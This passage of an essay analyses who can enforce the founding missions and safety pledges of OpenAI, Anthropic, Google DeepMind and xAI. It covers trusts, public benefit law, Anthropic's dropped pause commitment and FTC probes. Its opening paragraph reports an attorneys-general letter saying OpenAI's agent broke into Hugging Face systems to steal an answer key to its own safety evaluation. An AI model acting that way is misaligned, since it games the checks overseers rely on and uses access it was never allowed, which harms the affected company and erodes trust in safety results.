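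The break-in at Hugging Face is more serious. In a letter published in August by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), attorneys general from several states describe a hacking intrusion that lasted several days, in which OpenAI's agent tried "to steal an answer key" to its own safety evaluation. Executives reportedly put release dates ahead of security when staff warned them. If the company's directors had done the same, they would have broken the term that bars them from considering anything but the mission. Because that term doesn't bind executives, an attorney general would have to find out what the board and its safety committee knew.

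OpenAI had agreed that the company would publish the Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 leave out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival that is close to AGI. OpenAI can keep to the wording of the agreement by leaving the old Charter on its website, but Jennings and Bonta could reasonably ask which document its directors now follow.

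In September 2026 Not for Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreements and counted 20 concessions in the two states' documents. It still considers the safety term crucial, partly because the term stops directors from weighing shareholders' profits. A stock market listing would put more pressure on that term by adding many more shareholders who bought for profit. They could not vote on the company's directors unless the nonprofit agreed, and California would get its three weeks' notice first.

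## Labs that were never charities: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controls it. They lack that leverage over Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which began as companies. Nobody made tax-deductible gifts to them, and no charitable trust requires their property to be used for a particular purpose. Someone who relied on one of their founding missions could seek a remedy under company law, any contract she made, or the law against misleading consumers and investors. Her moral claim is the same as it would be against a charity, because Scanlon's principles apply to anyone who creates expectations.

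### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a Delaware public benefit corporation in 2021. One of them, Jack Clark, had introduced OpenAI to Congress as a nonprofit three years earlier. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Since the purpose is to develop advanced AI, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic betrays it by building more powerful models, and a critic would have to rely on the word "responsibly".

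The directors must balance this purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But those people can't sue to enforce this duty. Under Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

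Listing greatly reduces the stake that shareholders need to sue a company of this size. Shareholders in a private company worth $1 trillion need $20 billion of its shares, but once it lists they need only $2 million. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so anyone with $2 million in its shares can now bring a claim that only very large investors could have brought in October. OpenAI's business is still unlisted, and at its target valuation of $1.25 trillion the threshold would be $25 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, but a former employee would need many colleagues to join the suit.

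Winning is much harder than qualifying to sue. Delaware courts accept the directors' balance if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and didn't decide something that no sensible person would approve. A shareholder who merely thinks Anthropic should spend more on safety would lose.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders didn't want to leave the mission to ordinary shareholders, so they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a single share that lets it elect directors. Anthropic said it didn't expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The Trust was meant for extreme events and could, for example, ensure that managers tested future models for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing speed to market.

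Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, that the Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, puts that majority at four of the seven directors. But the Trust chooses just three directors by itself, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders have 50.1 percent of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. In a dispute with the founders, the Trust can therefore count on only three seats.

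The Trust may also be unable to prevent its own abolition. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders get a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need those votes, Anthropic's staff have a formal say in whether the safeguards survive, which OpenAI's staff never had.

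Members of the public have no say in enforcing the trust agreement. Before the listing, Anthropic disclosed that the company could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. An employee who joined because of the Trust could enforce the agreement only as part of such a group.

### What early investors and recruits heard

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen had a similar impression after talking with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in October 2022. Branwen thought Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only the second best. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said outperformed its peers on most common tests.

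Some employees have replied that holding back was a strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. It is hard to say who is right without Amodei's exact words. An investor who asked for an assurance and got one would have a good claim under Principle F, while one who heard only a plan was entitled to a warning if it changed. Two well-informed people came away believing much the same thing, which suggests that Amodei at least let them believe it.

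Early investors have certainly not lost money. But someone who invested to slow a race, and then helped pay for a faster one, is in much the same position as Nora, the imaginary OpenAI researcher who ended up richer. The value of their shares doesn't make up for the failure of the purpose they invested for.

Recruits could rely on a more definite commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic would stop training a model, or refuse to release it, if its safeguards weren't good enough. One employee has published a list of events that would lead them to resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy and the abolition of the Trust without a good replacement. They wrote parts of the list before joining. The list is good evidence because it records what mattered to the employee before there was anything to complain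 about, and hardly any of OpenAI's former staff have produced evidence of this quality.

### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promised to keep or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also set new safety goals, but these are "not hard commitments".

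Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

This is a serious argument about what would make the world safer, but a weaker excuse for breaking a commitment. Anthropic describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The commitment was supposed to withstand competition, much as OpenAI's nonprofit form was supposed to withstand a shortage of money. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Hobbes would have released Anthropic from the agreement only if something new had happened, and it already had plenty of rivals in 2023.

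Anthropic's best defence is that it never promised as much as people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there and argued for the change, says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A careful reader should have noticed that. But Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this. One critic recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that it had bound itself. People can reasonably believe a company's staff who tell them a commitment is binding, even if the policy has a clause allowing revision.

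Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks to what extent Anthropic broke its promises and benefited from people who had acted on them. Employees who joined because of the pledge have the strongest claim. Anthropic could foresee that they would rely on it, some did, and the company gained their work. Their loss is harder to establish, because Anthropic never reached the point where the pledge required it to pause, and so didn't break the pledge while it was in force. Employees can leave now that they know the policy has changed. But the new policy took effect the day Anthropic announced it, so outsiders, at least, had no chance to object first.

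Critics say Anthropic gave even less warning of an earlier change. In 2023 it committed to defining its tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current one. It removed the commitment in October 2024 and first acknowledged the removal in the change log for the March 2025 version.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that it's better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow in practice. That seems right about the 2026 decision, but it doesn't excuse making the commitment in 2023 if Anthropic already had reason to doubt that it would stop alone. Scanlon's principle of due care would forbid making a commitment despite such doubts.

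Anthropic has also kept to a position that lost it business. Early in 2026 it refused to allow the US military all lawful uses of its models, because these could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the court fight that followed. The refusal is good evidence that the mission affects whom Anthropic sells to, but weaker evidence about whether it would stop training a model.

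### What Anthropic tells shareholders

Anthropic is unusually blunt with investors about the dangers of its product, telling them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own people share this concern. Nolan adds that the company expects it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the same document, partly because it mentions extinction only briefly and otherwise tries to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz also says Anthropic indicates that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

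Unlike OpenAI's donors, people who buy shares because of the mission can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 over a materially false statement in the registration document, usually without proving that they relied on it. But they need a false statement of fact. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Ortutay, says "We strive to help bring humanity safely" into an era of powerful AI. That describes an effort, and a court is unlikely to treat it as a guarantee. Anthropic also warned buyers about the founders' votes and the balancing duty before they paid, which counts against shareholders who complain later.

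Ortutay writes that Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but that the motto was not binding. In 2014, the founders of an AI lab asked Google for a firmer commitment.

### Google DeepMind

Unlike most of OpenAI's supporters, DeepMind's founders secured terms before they handed anything over. They reportedly agreed to sell the London lab to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes and that Google would set up an ethics board. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in 2019 that a written agreement would give that board control of any AGI DeepMind built. The agreement has never become public, and Google never named the board's members.

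A sale is an exchange, so these promises were probably part of a contract, which makes them legally stronger than a mission statement. But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2016 because of the ban on military work was not a party. The parties can also agree to drop it.

DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

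Google's own staff had more success for a time. In 2018 their protests led it to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and it then published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Google removed that pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

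Hassabis was one of the people Google made its promise to in 2014. If he was content to see military work resume, he has little ground to complain that Google broke that promise, but his consent did not release Google from its promise to the others. It isn't clear whether the sale terms were still in force by then, because the pledge that Google removed was a separate, later one.

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. They argued that such work conflicted with DeepMind's mission and with Google's AI principles, which still contained the weapons pledge. The pledge was gone two years later, when Google signed a new agreement with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees then signed a letter against the agreement, and that 98 percent of voting DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union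 backed a bid for recognition. The union asked for a new commitment not to develop weapons.

DeepMind answered that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. Both statements can be true, because only existing union members had voted. On 20 May 2026 the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The company described the unions' request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. If the unions win recognition on those terms, Google won't have to bargain with them about weapons, but they would still make it easier for staff to act together, which has worked better at Google than any document.

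### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report on that impact. According to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the company ended this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI's critics say it never published a report.

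There is little evidence that anyone relied on xAI's status as a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was so general that almost any company could adopt it, and no investor or employee is known to have said that the status affected their decision. Musk's own lawyer may have been the clearest example of someone misled by it, since he was still describing xAI as a benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI in May 2025. Musk's conduct is a fair reason to doubt how much he values such commitments, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI kept the ones it made to him.

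| Lab | Who relied | On which words | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donors and some employees | The 2015 certificate and announcement; later the Charter and nonprofit control | The attorneys general; perhaps a large donor who sues in time |
| Anthropic | Some early investors and recruits | Private remarks about the frontier; the 2023 promise to pause | For the public benefit purpose, shareholders with $2 million in shares; for the promise, probably nobody |
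| Google DeepMind | Its founders, and perhaps later recruits | The 2014 sale terms; Google's 2018 principles | For the sale terms, the parties to the sale; for the principles, probably nobody |
| xAI | Nobody known | Its Nevada filing | Nobody, since it gave up the status |

### Deceptive statements and the FTC

Consumer protection law can apply to some of the statements that nobody in the table can enforce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive, or that any particular person relied on the statements. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' data and then offered the data for sale. A mission statement resembles a privacy policy in that a company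 addresses it to the public without negotiating it with anyone.

The FTC can pursue OpenAI and Anthropic now that they are companies, but it has little power over genuine charities and would have struggled to pursue the OpenAI nonprofit in 2016. In October 2026 it demanded documents from both companies in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, first reported in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

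The FTC's inquiry concerns safety incidents, not founding missions, and the agency hasn't accused either company of breaking the law. Its request for marketing materials could matter here because it lets the agency compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. The agency would have a stronger case over a false claim about how a lab tests its models than over an abandoned plan, if the company was sincere and announced the change, as Anthropic did in February.

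Customers can't sue under the FTC's statute, but California lets them sue over misleading advertising if they relied on it and lost money. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers complained that locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." contained foreign parts. The California Supreme Court held that buyers who wouldn't have bought the locks without the label had lost money, even though the locks worked. Someone who paid for Claude because of a false statement about Anthropic's safety practices could make the same argument, but to win she would have to prove that she relied on the statement.
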